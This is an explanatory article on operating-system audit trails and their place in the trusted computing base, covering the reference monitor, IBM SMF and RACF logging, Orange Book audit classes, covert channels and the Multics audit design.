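# Operating-system audit as part of the trusted computing base, from the Orange Book to kernel audit subsystems

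## What audit is and why it belongs in the trusted computing base

In operating-system audit, the operating system records actions relevant to security, such as logins, opening and deleting files, starting programs, and changing permissions. These records form an audit trail, which is protected and ordered by time so that an investigator can reconstruct what happened and trace each action to a person or process. Mainframe operating systems kept such records from the 1960s. The Orange Book, the US Department of Defense's 1983 evaluation criteria, required an audit trail for all but the lowest grades of "trusted" operating system. Solaris, macOS and Linux later acquired audit subsystems strongly influenced by those criteria.

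The Orange Book assigned audit recording to the trusted computing base (TCB), the core of hardware and software that enforces the system's access rules. This placement needs justification because an audit record does not by itself prevent any action, and each addition to the TCB makes it harder to check.

### Audit trails and application logs

Most programs keep a log, and a computer usually holds several kinds. The *Handbook of Computer Crime Investigation* distinguishes audit records from system logs and application logs. Audit records result from low-level requests to the operating system, while system logs come from operating-system programs that do not detect activity at the lowest level. Application logs come from programs such as web and e-mail servers. The contents can overlap. For example, Fresno State's *Operating System and Application Logging Guidelines* (2021) list the financial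 records each user accessed among the things an application log may hold, and an auditor would want that information too.

An audit trail differs from an application log mainly in who writes it. An application writes its own log, which requires write permission, so whoever controls the application can usually change the log too. This hardly matters for finding a bug or counting visitors, but an audit trail has to serve as evidence about people who may have good reason to deny what they did, and who may include the application's programmer. The second edition of the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, accordingly defines an audit trail as records that together provide "documentary evidence of processing". An operating system that keeps such a trail must therefore use something other than the audited program to write it, and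 must store it where that program's user cannot reach it.

An audit trail differs from an audit in the accountant's sense. NIST's handbook *An Introduction to Computer Security* reserves "auditing" for the review and analysis of controls. Writers on operating systems commonly use "audit" for both recording events and reading the records.

### Kernel, user space and the way between them

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. All other programs run in user space, where the processor blocks certain instructions and confines each program to its own memory. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes the minimum hardware needed to do this. A register holds the start and length of the memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. Instructions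 can change that register only when a processor bit, called the privileged state bit, is on. Only the supervisor, an older name for the kernel, runs with the bit on. A user program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that, in the same step, transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point.

A system call is a request that a program makes to the kernel, for example to open a file or start another program. The program specifies the service and supplies the details, the kernel performs or refuses the request, and control returns to the program. If the kernel and hardware work properly, a program in user space has no other way to gain access to a file on disk or a network connection.

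Audit records come in bursts and storage is slow, so kernels commonly hold records in a buffer, an area of memory, before writing them to storage. A power failure erases any records still in the buffer. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987), published by the National Computer Security Center, the Defense Department body that evaluated such systems, also warns that an intruder may modify records while they are in memory, even if the storage device can only be written once.

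A daemon is a program that runs in the background, usually from startup. An audit daemon takes records from the kernel and writes them to storage. It runs in user space, so it relies on the kernel to protect it, and a sufficiently privileged user can stop it like any other program.

### The reference monitor

The idea that later tied recording to access control came from a study of access control alone. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that the US Air Force had asked how people with different security clearances could safely share one computer. The panel saw the main danger as the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who programs the machine to subvert its operating system. Commercial systems offered no adequate defence, and as far as the panel knew, teams hired to break into them had always succeeded. The panel thought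 that even a failed attack would leave a system's security unknown, so confidence had to come from the design.

Anderson divides a system into subjects, the users and programs that act, and objects, the data, programs and devices they act on. A table with a row for each subject and a column for each object can then list every permitted kind of access, such as read, write or execute. The reference monitor is the idea that the system checks every reference by any program against such a list. The report calls the hardware and software that implement this idea the "reference validation mechanism", but later writers mostly call both the reference monitor. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the requests checked in an ordinary operating system as system calls and the like, made by users and processes to operate on files or sockets (the endpoints of network connections).

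The mechanism must have three properties, and Anderson gives a reason for each:

1. It must be tamperproof. If a user can alter the mechanism, its decisions are worth nothing.
2. The system must always invoke it. Where some group of programs escapes the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus themselves and have to meet the other two requirements.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the other two properties hold, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

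The property of always being invoked is now called complete mediation, a term from Saltzer and Schroeder. It means that no access can happen without passing the check. They extended the principle to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, a requirement that matters a great deal for audit.

The demand for smallness was older than Anderson's panel. Weissman, who later sat on the panel, had already set out in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System* to build the security controls as an isolated portion of the system so that they could be scrutinized. The three properties added a way to find flaws in a design before anyone attacked it. Anderson applied them to GCOS III, the operating system of the Honeywell 635. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the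 program needed the operating system for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran in a state in which the hardware suspended that check. The system therefore did not always invoke its own mechanism. If GCOS III itself was counted as the mechanism, it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions with its supporting software, far too many to analyse completely, and a string of successful penetrations had shown that it could be tampered with.

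### The trusted computing base

Few commercial operating systems of the following decade could have met the demand for smallness either. The Department of Defense still wanted criteria that would cover them, so it adopted a broader term, the trusted computing base. This is the full set of hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that enforce a system's security policy. It may be a small kernel built for the purpose or, in the worst case, the entire operating system. In practice, a component belongs to the trusted computing base if a fault in it could violate the policy. A text editor is outside if a fault in it cannot give its user a file that the rules deny. The login program is inside, even though it may run in user space, because a fault there could let one person act as another.

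According to the criteria, the more code the TCB contains, the harder it is to be confident that it does what a reference monitor must do, so a designer needs a reason for everything included in it. The National Computer Security Center includes the mechanisms that record audit events and turn recording on and off, and it requires the TCB to protect the stored trail. Someone who could modify any of these could act unrecorded or remove the traces afterwards. The tools that search and condense the trail can be outside the TCB, since a bad report leaves the underlying records intact. By this reasoning, an audit daemon that writes records to disk is part of the TCB, even though it is not in the kernel.

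An older argument from Saltzer and Schroeder points the same way. They considered whether a system could use reliable detection in place of strong prevention, as an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet ensures that a thief must damage the cabinet. They noted that computer systems rarely did this, because a break-in leaves no physical damage and a clever attacker can undo the internal records of tampering. Records are thus only as safe as the mechanism that keeps intruders away from them, and a recorder outside the TCB would need an equally strong mechanism of its own.

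### Recording at the point of the check

The recorder must be inside the TCB because it needs protection, but this does not determine where in the TCB it belongs, a question that was still unsettled in 1972. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, Anderson (1972) treated "security surveillance" separately from the reference monitor. He judged the audit schemes of the day, most of which grew out of accounting for machine time, too inflexible to detect intruders or assess damage. He wanted a system that could follow every transaction of a chosen user while also logging the use of several communication lines and all access to the files on a particular disk. He thought measuring points in hardware and programs would cost little, but the best way to use them was "not yet well understood", and he left it to exploratory research.

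The reference monitor's access check seems a natural place to generate audit records. If the monitor provides complete mediation, meaning that every access passes through the check, then recording each check records every access. If the recorder were anywhere else, designers would have to show separately that no access can bypass it, which for a large system is about as hard as building a second reference monitor. The facts needed for the record are also available at the check, because the decision depends on who is requesting access, to what, and what kind of access they want.

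Both premises can fail, however. Code that is exempt from the check also goes unrecorded, so on a system built like GCOS III the most powerful code would leave the fewest traces. And a check produces a lasting record only if nobody has configured the system to ignore that kind of event, the buffer has room and the record reaches the disk. Complete mediation guarantees an opportunity to record, but whether a lasting record results depends on the design of the audit subsystem and on its administrator.

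### A payroll file

Suppose a clerk with the account name rlee opens the March payroll file in the payroll program, which runs in user space under her account. The program requests that the kernel open the file. The kernel checks her identity against the file's permissions, allows the request, and returns a handle, a number the program uses each time it reads the file. The program then adds a line to its own log: rlee, March payroll, viewed, 09:14.

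That line depends on the payroll program. If rlee opens the file in a text editor or copies it with a command, the program never runs and logs nothing. An altered program can omit the line or put another clerk's name in it, since the name is only text that the program supplies. Even an unaltered program may crash after reading the file but before writing the line, or it may write the line and then be refused access, leaving a record of an access that never happened. And since the program writes to the log under rlee's account, she can probably edit the log herself unless an administrator has prevented it.

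A recorder in the kernel does not need the program's cooperation. The editor, the copying command and the altered payroll program must all make a system call to open the file, and the kernel must check each call before answering it. After the check, the kernel has the account it attached to the clerk's session at login, the file, the access she requested and its decision to allow or refuse it, so it can record them all. The clerk cannot alter the audit trail, because the same permissions that protect other people's files from her also protect it.

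The kernel's record is narrower than the program's, though. It shows that rlee opened the file, but not whose salary she looked up. On most systems it does not show how much she read either, because the kernel checks permission when it opens the file and afterwards relies on the handle. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards such remembered checks in access control: if an administrator withdraws her permission at 09:20, the open handle may still work. A recorder placed at the check also misses any later reads through that handle. If the payroll program is a shared service running under its own account, the kernel will attribute every access to the service, and only the service can link this one to rlee.

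Some rules exist only inside an application. Saltzer and Schroeder mention a salary file in which a user may see only salaries under $15,000. A kernel that controls access only to whole files can neither enforce this rule nor record a breach of it. When an application enforces the policy, the Department of Defense extends the TCB to include that part of the application, which must then meet the same standard as the operating system beneath it. An application can therefore produce a real audit trail, but only if someone examines and protects it as a security mechanism, which is rarely done for payroll programs.

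### Five tests for an audit mechanism

The designs of the following decades differ in nearly every detail, and five tests make them comparable.

The National Computer Security Center asks for enough information to "reconstruct a complete sequence of security-relevant events". An audit trail can be incomplete because an action took a path that the recorder does not cover, an administrator chose not to record it, or the record was lost on the way to storage. An investigator who finds nothing in the trail needs to be able to distinguish these cases from one in which nothing happened.

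Each audit record must match what the system actually did. A recorder in the kernel is more accurate than an application log, but it can still copy a detail at the wrong moment, or record what a program requested when the system did something else.

Ordinary users, intruders and administrators threaten the audit trail in different ways, and a design may protect the records from alteration by one group but not another. The trail may be tamper-resistant, meaning its records are hard to alter, or only tamper-evident, meaning alterations can be detected afterwards.

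The Department of Defense requires audit records detailed enough to trace an event to the individual who acted or on whose behalf a program acted. This was difficult in 1972, when, as Anderson observed, an operating-system service in most systems could not even determine which program had called it. Attribution also depends on the correct identification of users at login, which the reference monitor assumes. If someone logs in with a stolen password, even a complete and unaltered audit trail attributes their actions to the wrong person.

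Audit also depends on someone reviewing the trail, which no property of the TCB can ensure. The National Computer Security Center recommends reviewing it at least once a week and concedes that a week may be too long. It also expects the trail to deter misuse, which works only on people who know that the trail exists and that somebody uses it. A more complete audit mechanism usually makes review harder because it produces more records than anyone has time to read, a problem Anderson returned to in a 1980 report.

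## Mainframe records since the 1960s: SMF and RACF

System Management Facilities (SMF) has kept a shared record of activity on IBM mainframes since 1969. It began as the kind of machine-time accounting that Anderson found too inflexible for security work. SMF is still part of z/OS, IBM's current mainframe operating system, where it stores billing figures alongside security records from the Resource Access Control Facility (RACF), IBM's access-control product.

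### Accounting records that became evidence

IBM first offered SMF as an option in Release 18 of OS/360, the operating system for its System/360 computers. The *IBM 360 Operating Systems Release History* (2009) dates the release's announcement to July 1969 and its delivery to September. SMF then had 13 record types, according to the IBM guide that Merrill quotes in *The History of SMF*, and a second release in 1970 raised the number to 20. Merrill gives much of the credit for SMF to SHARE, an association of IBM's customers.

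IBM's *Planning for System Management Facilities* (1969) lists four purposes for SMF: accounting for jobs, monitoring jobs as they ran, accounting for data sets (the mainframe term for files), and tracking the use of disk volumes. It does not list detecting misuse, but SMF's data-set accounting recorded which job had used which data set and when, and an investigator needs the same facts. SMF's purpose changed slowly, and *Guideline of Major Job Accounting Systems* (Durbin, Kinney and colleagues, 1978), written for the US government, still classed it as a job accounting system.

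Processing overhead limited how much SMF could record. By the mid-1970s large sites found that it slowed their systems, and in 1977 IBM's designers estimated that each write to the SMF data set took about 60,000 machine instructions. In the specification that Merrill quotes, they noted that some components that should have been recording data were not, because of concern about this bottleneck. They expected a redesign to cut each write to about 2,500 instructions, and IBM released the new version in 1979.

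By 1984, when IBM published its *Resource Access Control Facility Auditor's Guide*, RACF had its own logging controls, a report writer and a designated auditor to use them. But in the z/OS 2.4 edition of the SMF manual, IBM's *Introduction to SMF* still lists billing first among eight uses and system security last. IBM intends the manual mainly for system programmers, who install and configure the operating system, and specifically for those "who support accounting and billing services" (*Abstract for MVS System Management Facility (SMF)*).

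### From component to archive

A component with an event to record, such as RACF or the job scheduler, builds a record and passes it to SMF. Each record begins with a standard header that holds its type number, the date and time, and a system identifier. Application programs can also submit records (Watson & Walker, 2012).

SMF keeps only the record types that system programmers list in a parameter file called SMFPRMxx, where the last two characters vary. Programmers can also install exits, their own routines that the operating system calls at fixed points. In the 1969 design, an exit ran just before SMF wrote the record for the end of a job. It could change the record, add others, or tell SMF not to write it. IBM urged customers to debug these routines thoroughly because they became part of the control program, where an error could crash the system repeatedly. This also made them part of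 the trusted computing base, although customers had written them and no evaluator had examined them.

A site can still suppress RACF records. BMC's AMI Defender forwards security events to a separate log server. BMC's *SMF 80 statement* describes an option that stops SMF from writing RACF records to its own data sets or log stream after AMI Defender has processed them. A site might choose this to save space, but its SMF archive would then contain no RACF events.

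SMF holds the remaining records in buffers. In the sample configuration in SHARE's *Protecting Your SMF Records with Quantum Safe Signatures*, they can stay there for up to 30 minutes before SMF writes them out. Another parameter determines whether the system halts or only issues a message when the buffers are full.

The first version of SMF wrote to a data set called SYS1.MANX. When that was full, it switched to a second, SYS1.MANY, while the operator ran a program to copy the first one elsewhere. Current systems can still record to data sets, or to log streams managed by a separate component called System Logger. In both cases a dump program later copies the records to ordinary data sets for analysis and archiving. The dump programs also have an exit that lets a site's own routine intercept records.

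### Record types and one refused request

The type number in the header determines the layout of the rest of the record. Many types also have subtypes.

SMF writes a type 14 record for a data set that a program opened for input and a type 15 record for one that it opened for output or update. In the 1969 design, it writes these records when the program closes the data set or when processing reaches the end of a volume. They therefore describe completed use, and a refused request leaves neither type because the program never opened the data set. The 1969 design records deletion and renaming separately, in types 17 and 18.

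Type 30 records cover job activity, including the processor time a job or task used. In 1971, the number marked the start of TSO, IBM's interactive time-sharing service. IBM reused it in the 1979 redesign, so anyone reading an old archive needs the manual for the right release.

Type 80 records hold RACF events. Suppose the payroll clerk rlee submits a job called PAYCOPY to copy the March payroll data set, this time without permission to read it. The table shows the main fields of the resulting record, with invented values. IBM's *Record type 80* defines these fields. The meaning of the violation flag comes from IBM's *Record Type 80* for z/VM, a related IBM system.

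| Offset in bytes | Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | SMF80RTY | 80 | RACF record |
| 6 | SMF80TME | 3,324,000 | 09:14:00, in hundredths of a second |
| 10 | SMF80DTE | 0126061F | Day 61 of 2026, which is 2 March |
| 14 | SMF80SID | SYSA | System that produced the record |
| 18 | SMF80DES | First bit on | The event is a violation |
| 20 | SMF80EVT | 2 | Access to a resource |
| 21 | SMF80EVQ | 1 | Insufficient authority |
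| 22 | SMF80USR | RLEE | User |
| 30 | SMF80GRP | PAYCLERK | Group to which the user was connected |
| 43 | SMF80REA | Flag bits | Why RACF logged the event |
| 54 | SMF80JBN | PAYCOPY | Job |

The name of the data set comes later, in a series of variable sections that each consist of a data type, a length and the data. An investigator has to read the event code and its qualifier together. With event code 2, a qualifier of 0 means a successful access, while a qualifier of 3 means that RACF issued a warning but still allowed the access, which an investigator could easily mistake for a refusal.

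### How RACF decides what to log

RACF keeps a profile for each protected resource or group of resources. The profile specifies who may use them and which access attempts to log. When a program tries to open a data set, the operating system calls RACF to check the profile, and RACF generates any log record as part of that check. This arrangement fits the reference monitor concept, but settings at several levels determine whether RACF logs the check.

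RACF always logs some events, including attempts to log in with an invalid password. It never logs the use of five commands that list or search profiles and users, because IBM does not consider these events essential to data security. That judgment is open to question, because an intruder may well begin by using these commands to look for weakly protected data, and RACF would have no record of the search.

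For each resource, the owner of the profile chooses whether to log successes, failures or both. By default, RACF logs only refused attempts, so it normally writes nothing when rlee opens the payroll data set with permission. That access would appear only in the type 14 record. The auditor can use a second setting, GLOBALAUDIT, to log more than the owner chose, but not less. According to RSH Consulting's *GLOBALAUDIT* (2023), anyone with permission to read the resource can look up the owner's setting, but only auditors can see GLOBALAUDIT. If a user checks the owner's setting before copying a file, the copy may therefore still be logged without the user knowing.

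The auditor can also track a single user by turning on the UAUDIT setting in that user's profile. RACF then logs every access check it makes for the user and nearly every RACF command the user issues. Anderson asked for something close to this in 1972.

Other settings apply to the whole system. They can log every change to RACF's database, every violation that a RACF command detects, or nearly all commands from administrators with the SPECIAL attribute. One setting, LOGOPTIONS, applies to a whole class of resources. Its ALWAYS option logs every attempt to use a resource in the class, and its NEVER option suppresses auditing for the class, regardless of what the owners have chosen, as IBM's *Owner-controlled logging* explains. Only a user with the AUDITOR attribute can change these system-wide settings.

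IBM lets a site install its own exit routine, which RACF runs during an access check. The exit can force or suppress a log record regardless of the logging settings, so the auditor's authority over logging depends on code that system programmers install.

### What a signature can detect

IBM added digital signatures to SMF in z/OS 2.2. *SMF Digital Signatures in z/OS 2.2* (Sofia, 2015) describes how they work. As SMF sends a block of records to System Logger, it computes a hash of each record, a short value that changes if the record changes. It also keeps a running hash for each record type and subtype. From time to time, it encrypts the running hash with a private key and writes the result to the log stream as a type 2 signature record. At the end of each recording interval, 30 minutes in the SHARE example, it writes a further signature that covers everything since the previous interval.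 These signature records also state how many records they cover and the start and end times. Since z/OS 2.4, SMF can add a second signature using an algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers, as SHARE describes.

To check an archive, the dump program IFASMFDP recomputes the hashes and uses the public key to compare them with the signed ones. It can detect altered, inserted or removed records and missing intervals. It stops at the first failure, and a person has to work out the cause, which may be innocent. In SHARE's example of a failed check, the report gives the reason as a period that ended partway through an interval. A missing first interval may mean that someone deleted records or that the operator entered the wrong start time.

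Signatures also depend on choices the site makes. They work only with log streams, and SMF does not sign records unless a system programmer turns signing on. IFASMFDL, the program that copies records out of a log stream, discards the signatures unless the operator tells it to keep them, and an archive without them cannot be checked. When RSH Consulting's *RACF Survey 94* (2019) asked sites how they recorded SMF data, 20 of the 41 that answered used only data sets, so they could not have signed their records. The survey is small and several years old, but it suggests that the feature's existence is a poor guide to how many archives it protects.

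Even a perfect validation result can show only that the trail has not changed since it was signed. If an exit suppressed the record of the refused PAYCOPY request, or if someone changed that record in the buffer, the signature would still match the incomplete or altered trail. Someone who could use the private key could also sign a forged trail. Signing makes tampering detectable from the log stream onwards, but access controls on the archive are needed to prevent it.

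In a 2024 request on the IBM Ideas Portal, *Signed SMF Records*, a customer asked for a way to validate records while copying them from the log stream, because reading them a second time wasted processor time. Someone replied that a check made during copying would not protect the copy from later changes, and IBM marked the request as not under consideration.

### Coverage and control

SMF's great strength is that so many components use it. IBM's *SMF records* lists types for cryptographic services, file-system activity, the system logger and changes in system status, as well as for jobs, data sets and RACF. The records share a header, so an investigator can put a refused request, the job that made it and the files that job opened into one sequence. From its early days, SMF also had a record type for lost data, which helps to distinguish a gap in the trail from a quiet period. That record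 type cannot reveal records that a parameter or an exit deliberately excluded.

The records are accurate about RACF's decisions but less exact about some details. The time in a type 80 record is when the record moved to the SMF buffer, slightly after the access check. When someone renames a resource, one of the variable sections may contain the old name, the new name or the general profile that covers either. RACF also usually stops looking for reasons to log an event once it has found one, so a count of records that result from UAUDIT, for example, may be too low.

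Actions are easy to attribute to users defined in RACF, since the record holds the user, group and job. For other users, RACF puts the job name in the user field. A program that analyses the trail must check for this, or it will report the job as a user.

SMF's accounting origins helped with review, because they gave people a reason to read the records every month. IBM designed a reporting program but cancelled it in June 1969, leaving the reports to its customers. Merrill, then at the insurer State Farm, began reading SMF records with the statistical package SAS in 1972. In 1974 he and his colleagues demonstrated the method at a SHARE meeting to more than 750 people, half of all those attending. They wanted to measure performance and costs, however, and a program written for that need not check for refused requests. RACF also sends a message about each violation to the security console,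 where an operator may see it at once.

Protection is weakest against system programmers. The auditor can make RACF generate a record, but a system programmer controls whether SMF accepts type 80 records, which exits see the record, and whether SMF signs it. US defence rules partly address this. STIG Viewer's *IBM z/OS ACF2 Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2026), which covers systems that run a competitor to RACF, directs the reviewer to check the SMFPRMxx file to confirm that SMF collects a minimum set of record types. This check would reveal a missing type, but the file alone cannot show whether an exit discards some records of a listed type.

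## The Orange Book's audit requirement from class C2 to A1, 1983 to 1991

When IBM's customers wrote exits for SMF, they added code to the trusted computing base of their own mainframes, and nobody outside had to examine it. The Orange Book introduced outside examination. A manufacturer could submit an operating system to the National Computer Security Center, where a team checked it against the criteria, published a report and rated the system. *Guidelines for Audit Log Mechanisms in Secure Computer Systems* (Brown, 1987) explains what this meant for audit. Brown, who worked at the Aerospace Corporation, wrote it to help the Center prepare its audit guide.

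### The evaluation classes

The criteria have four divisions. Division D holds systems that failed to qualify for a higher division. In division C (classes C1 and C2), file owners decide who may use their files. Division B (classes B1, B2 and B3) adds mandatory access control, in which the system gives every user session and every file a label, such as Secret, and enforces rules on those labels that file owners cannot waive. Division A has one class, A1, which requires a formal specification of the design. Each class includes the requirements of the classes below it.

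The Orange Book's requirements cover features, which are what the system can do, and assurance, which is the evidence that the features work and cannot be bypassed. Up to B1, the classes differ mainly in features, and evaluators relied mostly on testing. From B2 upwards, confidence comes increasingly from the structure of the design.

The Department of Defense's *Requirement Directory*, an appendix to the criteria, traces each requirement from class to class. The table lists the additions to the audit requirement recorded there and the main assurance requirements that affect the audit trail.

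| Class | Added to audit | Added assurance |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Nothing | Tests for obvious ways to bypass the protection |
| C2 | A trail that the TCB creates, maintains and protects, and that only authorized people can read. **Events:** logins, opening files, starting programs, deleting objects, actions of operators and administrators, other security-relevant events. **Fields:** date and time, user, type of event, success or failure, origin of a login, name of an object opened or deleted. **Selection:** by individual user. | A search for obvious flaws that would expose the audit data |
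| B1 | The object's security level, selection by that level, and overrides of the security markings on printed output | Analysis of design documents, source code and object code by a team that understands the system |
| B2 | Events that someone could use to exploit a covert storage channel | A search for covert storage channels, correction of all discovered flaws, control over changes to the TCB |
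| B3 | A mechanism that monitors the accumulation of suspect events, notifies the security administrator immediately when they exceed a threshold, and takes the least disruptive action to end them if they continue | A TCB of minimal complexity, and tests that find no design flaws |
| A1 | Nothing | A formal specification that someone has mapped to the source code, and formal methods in the search for covert channels |

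The Orange Book lists accountability among six fundamental requirements for a secure system, but class C1 does not require individual accountability and so has no audit requirement. C1 is intended for cooperating users who work with data of the same sensitivity. A C1 system may identify a user only as a member of a group, so an audit trail might not identify any individual. C2 requires the system to identify each user uniquely and to link that identity to every auditable action the user takes.

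Brown points out that the C2 text requires only that the TCB "be able to" record these events, so an administrator could run a C2 system with recording turned off. A buyer therefore had to check separately whether recording was on. Brown's quotation of the 1983 text lacks the phrase about other security-relevant events, so the phrase was probably added in the 1985 revision. Manufacturers and evaluators had to decide which other events it covered.

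In its 1987 guide, the National Computer Security Center also lists for C2 printed output and a description of any changes an administrator makes to the security databases, though neither appears in the criteria's audit paragraph. B1 adds events that involve security labels. For example, a site that prints cheques on special forms may need to suppress the Secret marking at the top and bottom of each page, and the system must be able to record that someone did so. It must also be able to record a change in the security level of a communication line and the import of unlabelled data.

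### Recorder, trail and switch

The guide's three protection rules require the TCB to protect the recorder, the stored trail and the switch that turns recording on and off. The rule for the trail also allows only audit personnel to read it. The National Computer Security Center requires a site to treat the trail as equal in sensitivity to the most sensitive data in the system. Brown gives two reasons. An intruder can infer a great deal from many harmless records read together, and records of failed logins may contain valid passwords, because people sometimes type a password where the system expects a user name. The Center recommends omitting unrecognized user names from the trail, although it acknowledges that they would help to detect break-ins and identify the culprit.

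Brown disagrees with the guide's decision to allow audit-trail search tools outside the TCB. He counts them as trusted software because they read data at the highest level and may write their results at a lower one, so a fault could disclose the higher-level data. The Center's position makes sense for integrity, but Brown's argument concerns secrecy, so a site that worries about both has reason to follow him.

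### What assurance adds to the trail

C2 systems depend on the audit trail more than systems in any higher class do, but protect it less. Brown calls the trail the major defence against unauthorized disclosure at C2, because the system has few structural protections. If a C2 system protects the trail only with ordinary file permissions, the trail is as vulnerable as any other file. An intruder who takes over the kernel can rewrite the trail, and C2 evaluators search only for obvious flaws. Brown recommends that the system always log attempts to read or write the TCB's memory and print those records on the operator's console, so that a paper record of the first attempt would survive even if the intruder later defeated the audit mechanism.

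At B1, if testers find a flaw, the manufacturer may neutralize it by auditing every use of the faulty mechanism instead of repairing it. This is a poor substitute if the flaw gives an intruder control of the audit mechanism, since the intruder can then erase the evidence. From B2 upward, the manufacturer must correct the flaw.

The higher classes also make it easier to show that every auditable event is recorded. At B3, designers must reduce the TCB to a simple mechanism made of well-defined modules. Brown argues that this reduces the number of places where the code must call the audit mechanism. If the design describes the system as a set of states and the permitted moves between them, some records may be unnecessary, because when only one sequence of moves leads to a state, recording that the system reached it is enough to reconstruct the sequence. At A1, designers can divide the formal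 specification until each component corresponds to at most one auditable event. Reviewers can then check the calls to the audit mechanism against a list.

A1 thus adds no new records, but it gives an investigator more reason to believe that an event with no record did not happen. However, the Department of Defense accepts a manual mapping between the specification and the source code, so a mistake in the mapping can leave an event unrecorded even if the proof is correct. Brown's scheme for omitting records is riskier because it assumes that the system behaves only as its designers specified, so it could omit the records needed to detect an intruder who has made the system behave otherwise.

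### Covert channels

Division B systems enforce two rules on labels. A program can read a file only if its level is at least as high as the file's, and it can write to a file only if its level is no higher than the file's. These rules prevent a program running at Secret from copying a Secret file into an Unclassified one. Labels can also contain categories, such as project names, with corresponding rules.

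A covert channel gets around these rules by sending data through something not meant to carry it. Suppose a Secret program and an Unclassified program share a disk. The Secret program fills the remaining space to send a 1 and leaves some free to send a 0. The Unclassified program then tries to create a file, and whether it succeeds reveals the bit. This is a covert storage channel, because the signal is the state of storage, here the amount of free space. In a covert timing channel, the signal depends on when something happens. Brown's example is two programs that use a clock to time their checks on whether a file is open or closed.

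A covert storage channel is hard to audit because the system permits every step. A recorder at the access check logs only ordinary requests and an ordinary error, with nothing to connect them. So at B2 the manufacturer must first search for storage channels, measure or estimate the maximum rate of each, and identify the events that could operate it. The design documents must also give the rates of known storage channels that audit cannot detect, so that a buyer can see what the audit trail will miss.

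The National Computer Security Center requires a B2 system to audit storage channels that exceed ten bits per second, and recommends the ability to audit those that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. Such limits do much more to protect long documents than short secrets. A page of 2,000 eight-bit characters takes about 27 minutes to leak at the first rate and nearly two days at the second. A 56-bit encryption key, the US standard length at the time, takes less than six seconds at the first rate and less than ten minutes at the second.

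At B3, audit is used to intervene as well as to record. The Center expects an alarm for repeated failed logins and for events that use timing channels faster than ten bits per second. If the events continue, the system might lock the user's terminal or end the suspect processes. The manufacturer need not prove that its response is the least disruptive possible, but halting the system should be the last resort. Brown adds that the criteria only require the alarm to cover activity the designers identified in advance, so an intruder with a new method might not trigger it.

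### One routine for checking and logging in Multics

While Honeywell was preparing its time-sharing system Multics for B2, Margulies (1984) compared the system with the audit requirement line by line in *Security Audit Trails*. The main parts of the Multics TCB were ring zero and ring one, the two most privileged protection levels, and the Answering Service, which handled logins.

He found many gaps. Rings zero and one recorded refused accesses but did not systematically record successful ones, and nothing recorded deletions. The system logged operators' actions without establishing who the operator was, and users could suppress the security markings on printed pages without leaving a record. Recording successes also required new code, because the logging routine in ring zero unlocked the directory that held the object. Its programmer had assumed that it would run only after a refusal, but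 after a successful check the calling program still needed the lock.

Margulies saw a deeper problem in how the programs were organized. Each of the many TCB programs that offered services to users found the requested object, looked up the user's access, decided whether to proceed, checked whether to record the event and called a logging utility. A reviewer therefore had to verify each program separately to be sure that the system made and recorded its decisions correctly. A program that omitted the logging call would leave a gap in the audit trail, even if its access decision was right.

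His solution was to put all these steps in one routine, `find_object_check_access`. If a user asks to delete a segment, the Multics equivalent of a file, the request proceeds as follows:

1. The program that receives the request passes the routine the operation, the user's name and authorization, and the name of the segment.
2. The routine finds the segment. If it cannot, it censors the error code, logs the failure if the settings call for it, and returns an error. The censoring presumably prevents the user from learning whether a hidden segment exists.
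3. The routine checks whether this user may perform this operation on this segment. It handles a refusal in the same way as a failed search.
4. If the user has permission, the routine logs a success, again subject to the settings, and returns a code of zero.
5. The first program deletes the segment only if it receives a zero.

The routine must receive the operation as input because the security policy lists operations and the access each requires. It can then make the whole decision, so a reviewer can check the policy by reading one program instead of dozens.

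The other programs still need some review, because one of them could skip the call, or declare a read and then delete the segment. Checking for these errors is simpler than checking a complete access decision. The routine also logs success before the work begins, so the record shows only that the system granted permission. If the system crashes between steps 4 and 5, the trail will contain a deletion that never took place.

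Margulies made an exception for searches. When Multics looked for a program to run, it might pass several segments that the user could not access before it reached the right one, and recording each as a violation would have filled the audit trail with false alarms. A special operation therefore stopped Multics from recording failures during a search. However, a user who could trigger such searches might be able to test for access without leaving a record.

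Ideally, the whole TCB would have shared one routine, but Margulies judged that this would require major restructuring. He settled for one routine in each subsystem, beginning with the subsystem that controlled directories. The others had to produce the required records in the next release but could keep their old structure for the time being, so their records still depended on the scattered calls he had criticized.

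### Flags and thresholds

Recording every event for every user would have slowed Multics too much, so Margulies gave administrators a set of audit flags for each user and each project. The system considers an event for recording if its flag is set for either the user or the project. He divided frequent events into finer categories than rare ones. Segments, directories, resources such as tape drives, and other user objects each have one flag for granted requests and another for refused ones.

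These flags take one of four values. The value `none` records nothing of that kind, and `modify_access` records only operations that change who can use an object. The value `modify` adds other changes, including creation and deletion, and `read` adds reading. An administrator could set `seg_deny=read` and `seg_grant=modify_access` to record every refused request for a segment but only those successful requests that changed access to it. Administrative actions have similar flags, but the system always records the most sensitive privileged operations.

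Three system-wide thresholds then set the minimum object label for recording a successful access, the minimum object label for recording a refused access, and the minimum user authorization for recording possible covert signals. The third threshold applies to the sender because a program with access only to unclassified data has little to leak.

Labels with categories do not form a simple scale, because two labels may each contain a category that the other lacks. Margulies therefore used a looser test. A label passes the threshold if

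level(label) ≥ level(threshold), or categories(label) ∩ categories(threshold) ≠ ∅.

If the threshold is Secret with the category Payroll, a Secret file passes whatever its categories. A Confidential file in Payroll also passes, because the two labels share a category, but a Confidential file in Medical does not. Since either the level or a shared category is enough, more files qualify for recording than if the test required both. The system does not record ordinary access to a file that fails the test, even if the user's flags are set, so an investigator has to know both the threshold and the flags before drawing conclusions from a missing record.

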